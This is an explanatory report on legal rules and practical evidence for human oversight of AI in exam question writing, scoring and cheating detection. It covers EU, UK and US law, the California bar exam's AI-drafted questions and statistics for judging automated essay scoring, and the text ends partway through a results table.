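The Act divides responsibility between the provider, usually the company that supplies the system, and the deployer, the organisation that uses it. Article 14 requires the provider of a high-risk system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Those overseeing it must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret its outputs, override or disregard them, and stop the system safely. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

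Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must also monitor the system, keep its automatic logs for at least six months where it controls them, and tell people when it uses a high-risk system to make or help make decisions about them. If the deployer has reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must inform the provider and the authorities and suspend its use. An employer must inform workers' representatives and the affected workers before it uses a high-risk system in the workplace.

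Neither article requires an examiner to read each essay. Article 14 normally forbids acting on a match from a remote biometric identification system until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. It contains no comparable rule for exam scores or cheating flags, for which oversight must be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". A chief examiner who monitors the engine, can reverse any score and can stop the run might therefore satisfy Article 14. This arrangement, known as human-on-the-loop oversight, would not satisfy Article 22 of the GDPR, which applies alongside the Act and depends on whether a person took part in the decision about the individual candidate.

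These oversight duties are not yet in force. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in July an amending law, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed them. Its stated reasons are the late preparation of technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. The duties will now apply to the education and employment entries from 2 December 2027, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. They will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that already have their own EU safety laws, which include medical devices, according to the National Law Review.

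A system put on the market before the Act's high-risk duties take effect may be exempt from them until its design changes significantly. A board that buys a system in 2026 should therefore write the oversight features it needs into the contract, since the Act may not require the supplier to add them.

### The United Kingdom's data law and Ofqual's rule on marking

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 loosened its rule on automated decisions by replacing Article 22 with four new articles, in force since 5 February 2026. An organisation may now automate most decisions that significantly affect people if it tells the person about the decision and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest it. UK data law therefore generally allows an automated decision to take effect before anyone reviews it, with human intervention available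 if the candidate asks.

The older, stricter approach still applies to special categories of data, such as health information, ethnic origin and biometric data used to identify someone. An organisation may not base a significant decision even partly on such data without meaningful human involvement, unless the person explicitly consents or the law provides for it on grounds of substantial public interest. This affects psychological assessments that use health information, and may affect exam monitoring if face matching contributes to a decision to void a result.

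Under the new articles, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The articles do not define "meaningful", but organisations must consider how far the decision rests on profiling, and ministers may make regulations on what counts as meaningful involvement. UK courts may take the SCHUFA judgment into account but do not have to follow it.

Ofqual is stricter about marking. Its conditions for the qualifications it regulates, which include GCSEs, A levels and many vocational qualifications, require assessors to understand the marking criteria and apply them accurately and consistently. Under Ofqual's policy, using AI as the sole mechanism for determining a student's mark does not comply. Williamson says this is because marking decisions require human judgement and because of the risks of bias, inaccuracy and lack of transparency. She describes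 the policy as covering a "sole or primary marker", which would also rule out letting the machine's mark stand for most essays while examiners read the rest.

Ofqual supports work on using AI to check human marking, for example by finding marks that a second examiner should review. The EU's draft guidelines also exempt software that looks for anomalies in instructors' marks, so this use of AI faces the fewest legal obstacles in both places. Much is unsettled about arrangements that fall between this use and AI as the sole marker. Williamson lists some possibilities, such as having people second-mark all or some responses, or having experts monitor only the statistics. She calls the amount of human involvement needed for accountability "a key regulatory question".

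A professional body that sets a licensing exam in England that Ofqual does not regulate must comply with data protection law but not with Ofqual's rule on marking. When cheating is suspected in a regulated qualification, a separate condition requires exam boards to use competent investigators with no personal interest in the outcome.

### California's test of human involvement, and Colorado's new law

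The United States has no general federal law on automated decisions, so requirements vary by state. California's privacy regulator adopted rules on automated decision-making technology that took effect on 1 January 2026. Businesses that already use such technology for significant decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply with that part of the rules.

The rules apply to decisions about hiring, pay, promotion and dismissal, and about admission to courses, educational credentials and expulsion. They bind for-profit businesses above a certain size or with enough personal data. They cover a large employer that uses an AI-scored hiring test, but not a public licensing board or a non-profit university.

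They apply when technology replaces human decision-making or substantially replaces it, which means that the business uses the output to make a decision without human involvement. To count as involved, a person must:

1. know how to interpret the output and use it to make the decision;
2. review and analyse the output, together with any other information relevant to the decision; and
3. have the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis.

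This wording is more precise than the European wording, though the content is much the same. A recruiter fails the second part if they understand the test and can overrule it but reject everyone below the cut-off without opening their applications. A junior assistant fails the third if they read every application carefully but can't change the outcome. The rules don't set a minimum time per case or a rate at which reviewers must disagree with the software. Reviewers could meet these requirements and still miss errors.

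If a person meets all three parts, the technology falls outside these rules. Otherwise the business must explain its use in advance, answer requests for information about how it reached a decision, and generally let people opt out. It need not offer the opt-out if people can appeal to a qualified human reviewer with authority to overturn the decision. Some hiring and admissions tools are also exempt from the opt-out if they work as intended and do not unlawfully discriminate. California therefore doesn't forbid employers from rejecting applicants automatically.

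A separate set of California regulations, in force since October 2025, applies the state's employment discrimination law to automated tools and requires employers to keep related records for four years. An employer can be liable for a discriminatory test whether or not a person reviewed its results.

Colorado passed a broad law on high-risk AI in 2024 but replaced it in May 2026, before it had taken effect. The new law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and covers technology that materially influences important decisions, including those about education and employment. After an adverse decision, organisations must explain the technology's role and give the person a chance to correct wrong data and to obtain meaningful human review, as far as that is commercially reasonable. Because the law covers technology that materially influences a decision even if a person makes it, having a recruiter approve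 each rejection would not by itself take a hiring test outside the law, though it might in California.

### What professional codes add

Professionals who carry out psychological assessments can owe duties beyond the general law. The American Psychological Association's ethics code, which is enforceable against the association's members, makes psychologists responsible for interpreting and using tests properly even when they rely on an automated scoring service. Under the association's advisory 2025 guidance on AI for health service psychologists, AI should support psychologists' judgement, and they remain responsible for the final decision.

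The New Zealand Psychologists Board's *Artificial Intelligence Guidelines* (2025) says psychologists should always review what an AI tool produces and should not delegate their services or opinions exclusively to it. The Board compares choosing an AI tool to choosing a psychological test. A psychologist doesn't need to know how to build the tool, but does need to know its purpose, its accuracy and whether it suits the client. The guidelines also say that not knowing how a tool uses data is no defence to a complaint.

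The Board also wants clients to give informed consent when AI plays a substantial role in an assessment or diagnosis, and it does not want anyone disadvantaged for refusing. If a psychologist follows the tool's advice automatically with little input of their own, the client should know this before consenting. This is in tension with the instruction to always review the output. The most natural reading is that disclosure is an additional duty and does not excuse the psychologist from reviewing the output.

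These guidelines are not binding by themselves, but a disciplinary body may use them to judge whether a psychologist was competent. New Zealand had no AI-specific legislation in 2025, so disciplinary proceedings may be a greater risk to a psychologist there than action by an AI regulator.

The main professional code for tests generally is still the 2014 edition of the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, which is under revision. It does not require a person to read each response. Under the *Standards*, when an algorithm scores complex answers, the developer should document what responses look like at each score level and the theory and evidence behind the algorithm. A testing programme that intends to cancel a score for suspected misconduct should explain the kind of evidence it has and give the test taker a timely opportunity to respond. In schools, a decision with a major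 effect on a student should take account of more than a single test score.

The *Standards* are not law, but American courts and regulators often consult them when someone challenges a test. On cheating, they call for more than most of the statutes do, since they include a chance for the candidate to respond before the programme cancels her score.

### The rules applied to the licensing exam

The table shows how each rule would apply to the candidate whose essay scored 58 and whose cheating probability was 0.83, assuming the rule covers the board's exam. For the two American states, the example is instead a large private employer using the same outputs to choose staff.

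| Rule and status in December 2026 | Essay score of 58 | Cheating flag of 0.83 | Rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22: in force | Counts as a decision if the board almost always follows it. It then needs a person's judgement or a legal exception. | The same, if the board voids nearly every result with such a flag. | A person with authority must consider her case, unless an exception applies. |
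| EU AI Act, high-risk duties: from 2 December 2027 | Competent people must oversee the engine and be able to override it. Nobody has to read every essay. | The same duties apply. The ban on inferring emotions is already in force. | The same duties apply if software turns the score into a rejection. |
| UK data law: in force | May stand without a person if she can obtain human intervention and contest the result. | The same, but a decision that uses face matching may need a person first. | May take effect automatically, with the same safeguards. |
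| Ofqual's conditions: in force | An examiner must mark the essay. AI may check the examiner's mark. | Competent, impartial people must investigate suspected cheating. | Software may apply the pass mark once an examiner has set the mark. |
| California's privacy rules: compliance due by 1 January 2027 | Matters once the employer uses it to decide whom to hire. | The same. | A person must meet the three-part test. Otherwise the employer owes notice and, with exceptions, an opt-out or a human appeal. |
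| Colorado's new law: from 1 January 2027 | Covered if it materially influences the hiring decision. | The same. | The applicant can ask for human review afterwards, where commercially reasonable. |
| 2014 *Standards*: current, but not law | The developer must document the evidence for the engine's scores. | She must have a chance to respond before the board cancels her score. | The board needs evidence that the score is good enough for refusing a licence. |

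## Where to place human review, from question writing to score report

Most of these rules require that people be able to oversee or correct an AI system, but few specify when in the making of a test they should do so. The timing matters because an examiner who carefully reads every finished essay cannot repair a self-contradictory question that all 20,000 candidates have already answered. A sensible rule is to put human review before the first step that is hard to undo or whose result later steps rely on.

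### What a faulty question costs at each step

Suppose a language model drafts the licensing board's essay question. Candidates must advise a client who wants to sue, and the mark scheme gives most of the credit for advising her to do so. But a date the model put in the scenario means the deadline for suing has passed. Most readers miss this, but the strongest candidates notice, advise her not to sue, and lose marks.

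If an expert spots the faulty date in the draft question, the board changes one line. If the board has already tried the question on candidates, it has to run the trial again, because the corrected version may be harder or easier. If the error is found after the exam, the board has 20,000 essays about a faulty scenario. It could drop one of 200 multiple-choice questions and score the rest, but this exam has only one essay question. The board must either hold the exam again or have examiners reread every essay under a new mark scheme, which takes about 3,300 hours. If the scoring engine was trained on marks given under the old scheme, it will also penalise the best answers. If the error is found after the results are released, some people are already practising who shouldn't be, and others have lost months of income.

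Early review takes little time by comparison. Suppose one draft question in fifty has a serious fault, and two experts who spend three hours each on a question catch four faults in five. Their six hours save an average of 0.02 × 0.8 × 3,300, or about 53 hours of rereading, not counting any harm to candidates that the review prevents.

By the same reasoning, some outputs need no approval. If a model suggests forty rough ideas for a scenario, nobody has to approve each one, because nothing depends on an idea until an author uses it. Approval covers only the version the reviewer saw, so if software later translates or shortens the question, somebody has to read it again before candidates see it.

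### Review points at the six stages

The table applies the rule to the licensing exam. Many of its risks and records come from *Artificial Intelligence and State Assessment Contracts* (Rupp, 2026), a set of model contract terms for US states that buy school tests. The reviewer qualifications are suggestions for this exam.

| Stage | AI output and main risk | Reviewer | What the reviewer checks | What must wait for approval | Record |
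|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defining the construct | A draft of what the exam measures, which may omit or exaggerate a skill | Experienced practitioners and a measurement specialist | Each element against approved professional standards | Writing questions | Sources, AI drafts, rejected alternatives, reasons |
| Writing questions | Questions and mark schemes, which may contain errors or bias | Two specialists in the topic and someone trained to spot bias | Accuracy, fairness, fit with the construct | Trying the question on candidates | AI origin, every version, edits, approvals |
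| Field testing and equating | Predicted difficulty and analysis code, where an error can shift the whole scale | A specialist in test statistics who did not run the analysis | Predictions against real answers; results of rerunning the code | Using the question or scale in a live exam | Data, code, departures from the AI's advice |
| Administration | Cheating flags, pauses and reworded instructions, which may harm honest candidates | A trained investigator; an accessibility specialist for rewording | The recording, approved adjustments, the candidate's explanation | Investigating a candidate; withholding or voiding a result; switching on an automatic feature | Flag, evidence, reply, decision |
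| Scoring | Marks, which may be wrong for one essay or for a whole group | The chief examiner and a statistician for the engine; a trained examiner for single essays | Evidence for this version of the engine; the essay against the mark scheme | Marking with a new version; releasing any mark the board has sent to an examiner | Engine version, who or what marked each essay, all changes |
| Reporting | Explanations and advice, which may include invented figures | A subject specialist and a measurement specialist | Each statement against the evidence; whether readers understand it | Sending reports | Approved wording, the rule for selecting it |

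A mistake in defining the construct is the hardest to notice later, because every question is based on that definition. Professional syllabuses list many rules but include little on judgement, so a model that summarises them could produce a plausible specification for an exam that mostly tests memory. Questions written to that specification would pass every check against it. Rupp wants a committee to consider alternative formulations before approving one, which makes an omission easier to see.

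AI can help check questions as well as write them, but the published results are mixed. Lorié and Dadey cite a 2024 study by Gorgun and Bulut in which a model classed 18% of bad reading questions as good. Another 2024 study, by Bedi and colleagues, found that a group of models missed 17% of the medical licensing questions that clinicians had judged flawed. Current models are much better at finding errors, so these rates are probably out of date, and a board would have to measure its own. It makes sense to run the software first and give its comments to human reviewers. A record of the reviewers' edits can also help show that an AI-generated question has enough human authorship for copyright protection in the United States. Copyright is the main means of getting leaked questions taken off a website.

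Expert approval does not show how hard a question is. Researchers have tried to reduce the need for trials by having models answer questions in place of candidates. Lorié and Dadey describe work by Liu, Bhandari and Pardos (2025), who added simulated answers to a small set of real ones. The estimates were better than those from the small set alone but worse than those from a full set of real answers. Under Rupp's terms, predictions and simulations may inform a trial's design, but real answers must remain the main basis for the scale.

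The board also has to set its pass mark. Lewis and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT-5 to act as an expert panellist and set two cut scores, the marks that separate one level from the next. One was within the margin of error of the human panel's cut score. A newer model might come closer, but the board would still have to adopt and defend the pass mark before applying it to anyone, because the mark is a judgment about how much competence the public should demand of a practitioner.

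During the exam, an automatic pause takes effect before anyone can approve it. The board can have a supervisor confirm each pause, or it can turn automatic pauses off and have the software raise a silent alert instead. Live rewording also reaches the candidate before anyone can approve it. Simplifying an instruction may help a candidate with a disability, but simplifying a passage in a reading test changes what the test measures. A specialist can approve rewordings in advance and restrict the software to them.

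Scoring needs approval for both individual marks and the engine that produces them. Examiners can correct a single mark, but the same engine scores all 20,000 essays. The board should therefore approve each version of the engine, after statistical tests of its marks, before it scores anything that counts. If the supplier updates the model halfway through marking, that approval no longer applies. Rupp's terms require the state's consent to any fundamental change in the model, its training data or its thresholds.

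Candidates act on score reports, so a misleading report can do harm even though the result is already fixed. Lorié and Dadey consider text written afresh for each person much harder to validate than text chosen from a fixed set, and they expect large programmes to stay with fixed sets for now. For the licensing board, experts could approve forty paragraphs before the exam, along with the rule that matches paragraphs to results. The reports should also agree with the scores. If a separate model generates feedback from the essays, and a candidate who passed receives a report saying she cannot analyse a client's problem, the board has issued two conflicting judgements of the same work.

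### Whether the reviewer can reject the output

A review point achieves little if the reviewer has no real way to reject the AI's output. Lorié and Dadey arrange uses of AI on a continuum by how much people depend on the system. That dependence varies with the setting and the person's knowledge.

In the example at the low end, content experts use a purpose-built system to draft sample test questions. The experts know the subject well enough to accept, change or reject each draft. If the system produces nothing usable, they can find material elsewhere.

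Lorié and Dadey's example at the high end is the school software described earlier, which turns pupils' answers directly into recommendations for teachers. Teachers know how to plan lessons from test results, but that expertise doesn't help them judge advice whose basis they cannot see. If the recommendations are part of a larger software programme in which every pupil is enrolled, teachers depend on it even more. Lorié and Dadey suggest basing the recommendations on a sound model of what the test measures, letting teachers ask for the reasons behind them, and making it easy to teach something outside the programme.

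Dependence therefore has two parts, which a board should check separately: whether the reviewer could recognise a bad output, and whether they could do anything about it. A specialist who finds a legal error in a question the night before the exam has recognised the bad output but has no alternative to using it.

The continuum is a rule of thumb that helps in judging whether a reviewer could stop an error, but it doesn't show whether the reviewer's changes would improve the results. Lorié and Dadey treat more dependence as meaning less oversight and a greater potential threat to validity. But the research comparing experts with formulas found that people often make predictions worse by departing from a good rule. A recruiter who can easily overrule a well-tested formula depends on it very little and may choose worse applicants as a result.

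### Writing approval into the contract

Suppliers carry out much of this work, so a board that wants a review point usually has to put it in the contract. Rupp's terms cover four kinds of output:

- **Content:** committees or designated officials keep final approval of all test content, including anything AI has drafted or revised.
- **Scores:** AI recommendations on scoring are never the sole basis for a high-stakes decision, and a person documents the review.
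- **Flags:** cheating flags are preliminary, and people decide on investigations, invalidated results and sanctions.
- **Reports:** AI-written material remains a draft until the state or its representatives approve it.

The supplier must also log inputs, outputs, reviewers' actions and final decisions, and hand over the logs on request. It may not relax the extra checks used in a pilot without written approval based on evidence.

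These terms don't settle when an AI score may take effect without a human marker. One clause forbids any AI output from triggering a high-stakes action alone. Another requires the supplier to document when outputs "are accepted automatically", and a third allows rules under which AI marks some responses without a human marker. If failing the licensing exam is a high-stakes action, the engine's score of 58 cannot fail a candidate by itself, even if the rules for sending essays to examiners would allow it. Rupp offers the clauses as general guidance, notes that some are variations on each other, and advises states to check the whole set for conflicts.

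The main text of Rupp's guide requires human acceptance of scores, flags and reports "in defined decision contexts". A board should replace that phrase with its own list of the acts that must wait for approval and the role that approves each one. It should also avoid relying on the words "sole basis", because software that fails a candidate by combining her essay score with an automatic identity check has used two inputs without any person considering her case.

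International guidance gives a board less to enforce. The International Test Commission and Association of Test Publishers' *Guidelines for Technology-Based Assessment* (2022) has eleven chapters of guidelines, according to an overview from SIOP, the American society for workplace psychologists. Scoring and reporting have their own chapters, as do security, privacy and accessibility, which matter at every stage, but defining the construct does not. An update in July 2025 added guidance on generative AI and expanded the coverage of privacy and responsible AI use. The Association of Test Publishers presents the guidelines as information about good practice, not as mandatory rules. They are still a useful supplement to Rupp's clauses, partly because they cover interrupted tests and the scoring of incomplete ones.

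### The California bar exam of February 2025

About 4,200 people sat California's exam for new lawyers in February 2025. The State Bar, which runs it, had previously used multiple-choice questions from the National Conference of Bar Examiners, which does not allow remote exams. The State Bar wanted to offer a remote exam, partly to save money, so it commissioned new questions from the test-preparation company Kaplan. The California State Auditor's *The February 2025 Bar Exam* (2026) found that this left six months to write and check the questions, a process that may take the National Conference up to three years.

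In the autumn of 2024, State Bar of California staff realised they were short of questions, first for a trial and then for certain topics in the bar exam itself. They turned to ACS Ventures, which the State Bar had hired for statistical work. ACS wrote prompts and ran them through ChatGPT, according to the State Bar's *Request That the Supreme Court Approve Proposed Raw Passing Score*, filed in April 2025. ACS edited the drafts for structure but did not check them for legal accuracy, bias or suitability for new lawyers. Of the 200 questions in the final exam, 29 came from these drafts. A critic quoted in ABA Journal's *Some of California's troubled bar exam drafted by non-lawyers with AI help* called the use of questions from non-lawyers "irresponsible and reckless".

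Having non-lawyers draft questions is not necessarily a problem if lawyers check the drafts in time. Panels of law teachers and recently qualified lawyers reviewed the questions without knowing where each had come from, but the State Bar had not documented what qualifications panellists needed. It then gave all 200 questions, across seven legal subjects, to a single expert, whereas the national body uses fourteen experts, two for each subject.

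The timing made things worse. The State Bar's last chance to return to the national questions was 1 November, a week before it held its trial of 49 new ones. The expert had not reviewed 33 of those 49. Twenty-three of the unreviewed questions performed well enough to go into the exam, where the State Bar used them as benchmarks for judging the others. By then it did not want to edit them, because a changed question would lose its trial data. If the expert had reviewed the questions before the trial, the State Bar could have edited them without losing data.

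An expert's reading counts as a review point only if it happens early enough to correct the questions. Twelve days before the exam, the State Bar asked the expert for a final review of all 200 questions. He found 60 that needed minor corrections and six more that might be legally wrong. Staff had already printed the papers and uploaded the questions, so candidates answered them uncorrected. The State Bar later excluded the six from scoring. This late review may explain why the petition stated that an expert had reviewed every question before the exam, while the auditor found that 23 had appeared without his review.

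The State Bar eventually dropped 29 questions from scoring. The table uses figures from its petition. Discrimination measures how well a question separates strong candidates from weak ones, and the State Bar aimed for a value above 0.10.

| Source of questions | On the exam | Dropped | Share dropped | Average discrimination of those scored |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| ACS, using ChatGPT | 29 | 6 | 21% | 0.18 |
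| Kaplan | 117 | 17 | 15% | 0.21 |
| State Bar's exam for first-year law students | 54 | 6 | 11% | 0.19 |

The AI-drafted questions did slightly worse, but there were only 29 of them, so the gap could easily be chance. All six that the State Bar dropped had negative discrimination, meaning weaker candidates were more likely than stronger ones to get them right, yet the lawyers' panels had approved them. Expert reading, in turn, found legal doubts about two questions that had done well statistically in the November trial. A board needs both expert review and statistical checks, with expert review first.

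The auditor criticised how the State Bar handled AI drafting rather than the use of AI itself. The State Bar's contract with Kaplan had terms on AI, but its contract with ACS did not, and nobody still at the State Bar could identify who had decided to ask ACS for questions. Staff did not tell the executive director or the governing board about the AI drafting. Bloomberg Law's *California Supreme Court Wants Bar to Explain AI Exam Questions* (2025) reported that the judges of the state's Supreme Court, who have ultimate authority over admission to practise law, did not know either. ACS also led the review panels and later analysed how the questions had performed, so it helped to assess its own work.

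Candidates also faced crashes and frozen screens, and the State Bar made large scoring adjustments because of them. The adjustments raised the pass rate from about 36% to about 65%, so the rise does not measure how bad the AI-drafted questions were. The court lowered the raw pass mark and ordered a return to the national multiple-choice questions, according to At the Lectern's *February bar exam passing score lowered*. The State Bar has since set written criteria for panellists and planned for 21 subject experts, three per subject. The auditor also wants it to separate writing questions from approving them.

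### The Duolingo English Test

The Duolingo English Test, which many universities accept as evidence of an applicant's English, uses AI much more widely. People review its questions before candidates see them. In the two projects mentioned earlier, expert reviewers rejected a good deal of the machine-written material. The reading questions they approved still had weaknesses that only candidates' answers could reveal. Lorié and Dadey report that these questions tended to be easy, and that many did a poor job of distinguishing strong candidates from weak ones.

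In one adaptive writing task, the candidate writes a response and software then chooses a follow-up prompt to suit it. AI generates the prompts before the test, so experts can read them in advance. The worst error the software can make during the test is to choose a poorly matched prompt. If a model wrote each prompt during the test, no one could check the wording before the candidate had to answer.

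Duolingo divides the remaining work between people and machines differently from most exam boards. Its technical manuals from the early 2020s describe software that scores every answer, including speech and writing. Human proctors review the recording of each session for suspicious behaviour, which AI helps them spot, before the company certifies the result. No examiner has to read what a candidate wrote, so a score can take effect without a person checking it. The candidate's protection against a wrong score therefore depends on how well Duolingo has tested the scoring engine.

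## The evidence needed before an automated score can stand

A supplier that wants its engine to mark without examiners usually reports how closely the engine's marks match examiners' marks. A board needs that figure, but an engine can do well on it and still fail the wrong candidates, reward the wrong qualities or mark one group too harshly. If the engine works alone, as Duolingo's does, there is no examiner to notice these errors.

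### Three measures of agreement

Suppose the licensing board tries its engine on 100 essays that examiners have already marked. Marks run from 1 to 3, and a candidate needs at least a 2 to pass.

| Examiner's mark | Engine gives 1 | Engine gives 2 | Engine gives 3 | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 16 | 4 | 0 | 20 |
| 2 | 5 | 40 | 5 | 50 |
| 3 | 0 | 6 | 24 | 30 |
| Total | 21 | 50 | 29 | 100 |

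Exact agreement is the share of essays that get the same mark from the engine and the examiners. Here it is 16 + 40 + 24 out of 100, or 80%. The measure is easy to understand, but it counts a miss by two marks the same as a miss by one, and it includes matches that occur by chance. If the engine had assigned its 21 ones, 50 twos and 29 threes at random, it would still have matched the examiners on about 38 essays.

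Quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) deals with both problems by comparing the disagreement in the table with the disagreement that chance would produce:

QWK = 1 − (Σ *w* × *O*) / (Σ *w* × *E*)

The sums run over every cell of the table. *O* is the number of essays in a cell, and *E* is the number expected there by chance, which is the row total times the column total, divided by 100. The weight *w* is the square of the difference between the two marks, so it is 0 for a match, 1 for a miss by one mark and 4 for a miss by two. All 20 disagreements here are one mark apart, so the top sum is 20. The bottom sum is 98.4, of which the top right cell contributes 23.2 (*E* is 20 × 29 / 100 = 5.8, and the weight is 4). QWK is therefore 1 − 20 / 98.4, or about 0.80. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

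The standardised mean difference (SMD) shows whether the engine marks higher or lower than the examiners on average. It is the engine's average mark minus the examiners' average, divided by the standard deviation of the examiners' marks. The averages are 2.08 and 2.10 and the standard deviation is 0.70, so the SMD is about −0.03, which means the engine marks very slightly lower. The Texas Education Agency's *2024 STAAR Hybrid Scoring Study* used the same three measures to assess the scoring of the state's school tests.

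The engine looks good on all three, yet nine of the 100 candidates get a different result. It passes four whom the examiners failed and fails five whom they passed. At that rate, results would change for 1,800 of the board's 20,000 candidates. A sample of 100 is too small to estimate the rate precisely, and the true figure could plausibly be from 5% to 16%.

None of the three measures depends on where the pass mark lies. Suppose the engine made all 20 of its errors between 1 and 2, ten in each direction. QWK would still be about 0.80, but 20 candidates would get a different result. If it made all 20 between 2 and 3, QWK would be the same and nobody's result would change. The board should therefore count wrong passes and wrong fails directly and report them separately.

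### The thresholds of 2012

For years many testing programmes have judged engines by thresholds from Williamson, Xi and Breyer (2012), in *A Framework for Evaluation and Use of Automated Scoring*. (This is David Williamson, not the Williamson who wrote Ofqual's working paper.) They proposed that:

- QWK between the engine and the examiners should be at least 0.70;
- it should be less than 0.10 below the QWK between two examiners; and
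- the SMD should be less than 0.15 in either direction.

The engine in the example meets the first and third. Whether it meets the second depends on how well two examiners agree on the same essays.

Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues (2023) explain in *Exploration of the Proportional Reduction in Mean-Squared Error for Evaluating Automated Scores* that 0.70 is used because a correlation of that size accounts for roughly half of the variation in marks (0.70 squared is 0.49). This convention is sensible but has no particular connection to how many wrong results a licensing board can tolerate.

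The thresholds were also meant for an engine that works alongside an examiner, either checking the examiner's mark or contributing to a joint one. The 2012 framework advised that an engine marking alone might need stricter criteria. If an engine working with an examiner gives an essay eight marks too few, the difference between their marks can bring in another examiner, and even a simple average loses the candidate only four marks. The candidate would lose all eight if the engine marked alone, with no second mark to reveal the error.

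Another problem with a universal threshold is that QWK depends on how much candidates' scores vary. Suppose the examiners and the engine each give 10 ones, 80 twos and 10 threes. If the engine again misses 20 essays by one mark, five in each direction at each boundary, exact agreement is still 80%. But QWK falls to 0.50, because with so many twos, more scores would match by chance. Ten candidates get a different result, compared with nine before, yet a threshold of 0.70 would accept the earlier engine and reject this one.

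Later guidance has moved away from fixed numbers. *Best Practices for Constructed-Response Scoring*, a 2022 ETS guide by McCaffrey, Casabianca and colleagues (cited by Williamson in the Ofqual paper), says that these measures generally have no single acceptable value. A programme has to set its own and justify it by the test's design, how the scores are used and the harm errors could do. For example, an engine can do less harm when it marks one short answer alongside 200 multiple-choice questions than when it marks a test's only essay.

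Casabianca and colleagues also give an example of a question that passes the old tests and fails another. Its QWK was 0.86 and its SMD was 0.01, but its proportional reduction in mean-squared error (PRMSE) was only 0.25. PRMSE compares the engine's marks with each answer's "true score", meaning the average mark it would get from a very large number of examiners:

PRMSE = 1 − (average squared error of the engine's marks) / (variance of the true scores)

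An engine that predicted every true score perfectly would have a PRMSE of 1, and one that gave every candidate the average mark would have a PRMSE of 0. Casabianca and colleagues do not explain the conflict, and one question may be an outlier, but the conflict is a good reason to calculate both measures. PRMSE requires at least some answers with two or more independent human marks, which a board should collect anyway. The Center for Assessment's *Understanding and Mitigating Rater Inaccuracies in Educational Assessment Scoring* warns that agreement statistics cannot show the amount or type of error in marks, and that the usual thresholds may allow too much error in tests with many written questions.

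### The validity argument

Ofqual's paper, published in January 2026, puts agreement inside a larger validity argument. This is a chain of reasoning from what candidates write to what the board does about it, with evidence for each step. One framework that Williamson uses, by Shaw and Crisp (2015), has five questions. For the licensing exam they would be:

1. Does the essay question make candidates use the skills the board wants to measure?
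2. Do the marks reflect how well they used them?
3. Does the exam cover enough of those skills?
4. Does a good result indicate wider competence?
5. Does it indicate how well someone will practise, so that the board can reasonably refuse a licence because of a bad one?

Replacing examiners with a scoring engine affects the second question. It can also affect the first, because candidates who know that software will mark their essays may write differently.

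The board also has to decide what it is claiming about the engine. It might claim only that the engine predicts the mark an examiner would give, by whatever means, or that it complements examiners by judging some qualities better than they do and others worse. It might instead claim that the engine replicates their marking, faults included, or improves on it. Agreement with examiners by itself supports only the claim about prediction, which is a weak basis for refusing a licence because even a count of commas can help predict marks.

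Experts could inspect the features that older engines scored, such as grammatical errors, because designers had chosen them, but nobody can read a large language model's marking criteria from its internal workings in the same way. Ofqual requires markers to consider all the admissible evidence in a candidate's answer, and Williamson points out that without further tests a board could not tell whether an engine had ignored the second half of an essay. Ferrara and Qunbar (2022), whom she quotes, would accept less than a full explanation. They would count automated scores as valid if the engine's marks are at least as accurate as examiners' and "significant portions" of what it uses are explainable and relevant, though nobody has settled how large those portions must be.

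A board can gather some evidence about an automated score by changing essays and checking how the marks change. The mark should hardly change if the board moves the decisive piece of advice from the first page to the last, but it should drop if the board deletes the second half of the essay. These tests belong with the earlier ones, in which the board reverses an essay's advice or rewrites it in plainer words.

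### Errors that examiners and engines share

Human marks limit how strong the evidence can be, because an engine trained on them can reproduce the examiners' shared prejudices and still match their marks. Disagreement between an engine and an examiner also differs somewhat from disagreement between two examiners, because an engine can make the same error every time, while examiners' individual quirks tend to cancel out over many essays.

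One remedy is to have more people mark each essay used to test a model. Wilkens, Cardon and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Essay Scoring and Language Certification*, did this for the TCF, a French test used for purposes including citizenship and immigration to Canada. They trained eight types of model on 27,683 essays, most of them marked by two raters, on a six-level scale from A1 (beginner) to C2. They then tested the models on 961 more essays, each rated by 9 to 55 people.

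| Marker, compared with the large panel | QWK | Exact agreement | Within one level |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Best single model | 0.92 | 67% | 99% |
| First rater, drawn at random | 0.88 | 59% | 96% |
| Second rater, drawn at random | 0.89 | 65% | 96% |

The best model therefore agreed with the panel slightly more closely than an individual rater did. In the larger collection, it had exactly matched the two-rater marks on only 60% of essays, so noise in the human marks had probably made it look worse than it was. This is good evidence that a specially trained engine can equal one trained person at this task. But the model still put a third of the essays at the wrong level, even though its QWK of 0.92 would satisfy any threshold in common use. An error of one level can determine whether someone who needs B2 for citizenship meets the requirement.

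Having a second AI system check the first may add little. In March 2026, Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues had GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash mark 761 psychology assignments from three British universities (*Machine—human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments*). The researchers gave the models no marked examples. They used 153 assignments to choose prompts and the other 608 to test the results.

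All three models pulled marks towards a point near 60. A ten-mark difference between two assignments shrank to about three marks. On average, the models marked work 11.6 marks higher than the universities had if its university mark was below 50, and 11.9 marks lower if it was 70 or above. Some shrinkage would appear even if a model always gave the true score, because an extreme mark often comes partly from an unusually generous or harsh examiner. For each extra mark from a single examiner, such a model's mark would rise by *r* on average, where *r* is the correlation between two examiners. Published figures for *r* on comparable work run from 0.47 to 0.93. The three models' marks rose by only 0.25 to 0.30, so unreliable human marking is unlikely to explain most of the shrinkage.

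All three models also erred in the same direction on 63% of assignments, compared with the 19% expected if their errors were independent. Averaging their marks did not reliably beat the best single model. The models agreed with one another most at the university where they agreed least with human markers, so a board that treats agreement between AI systems as a sign of accuracy could be badly misled.

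Corsi and colleagues tried to correct the marks afterwards, and the results for Claude show how the choice of measure matters.

| Claude's marks | QWK | Average error in marks |
|---|---:|---:|
| As given | 0.39 | 7.4 |
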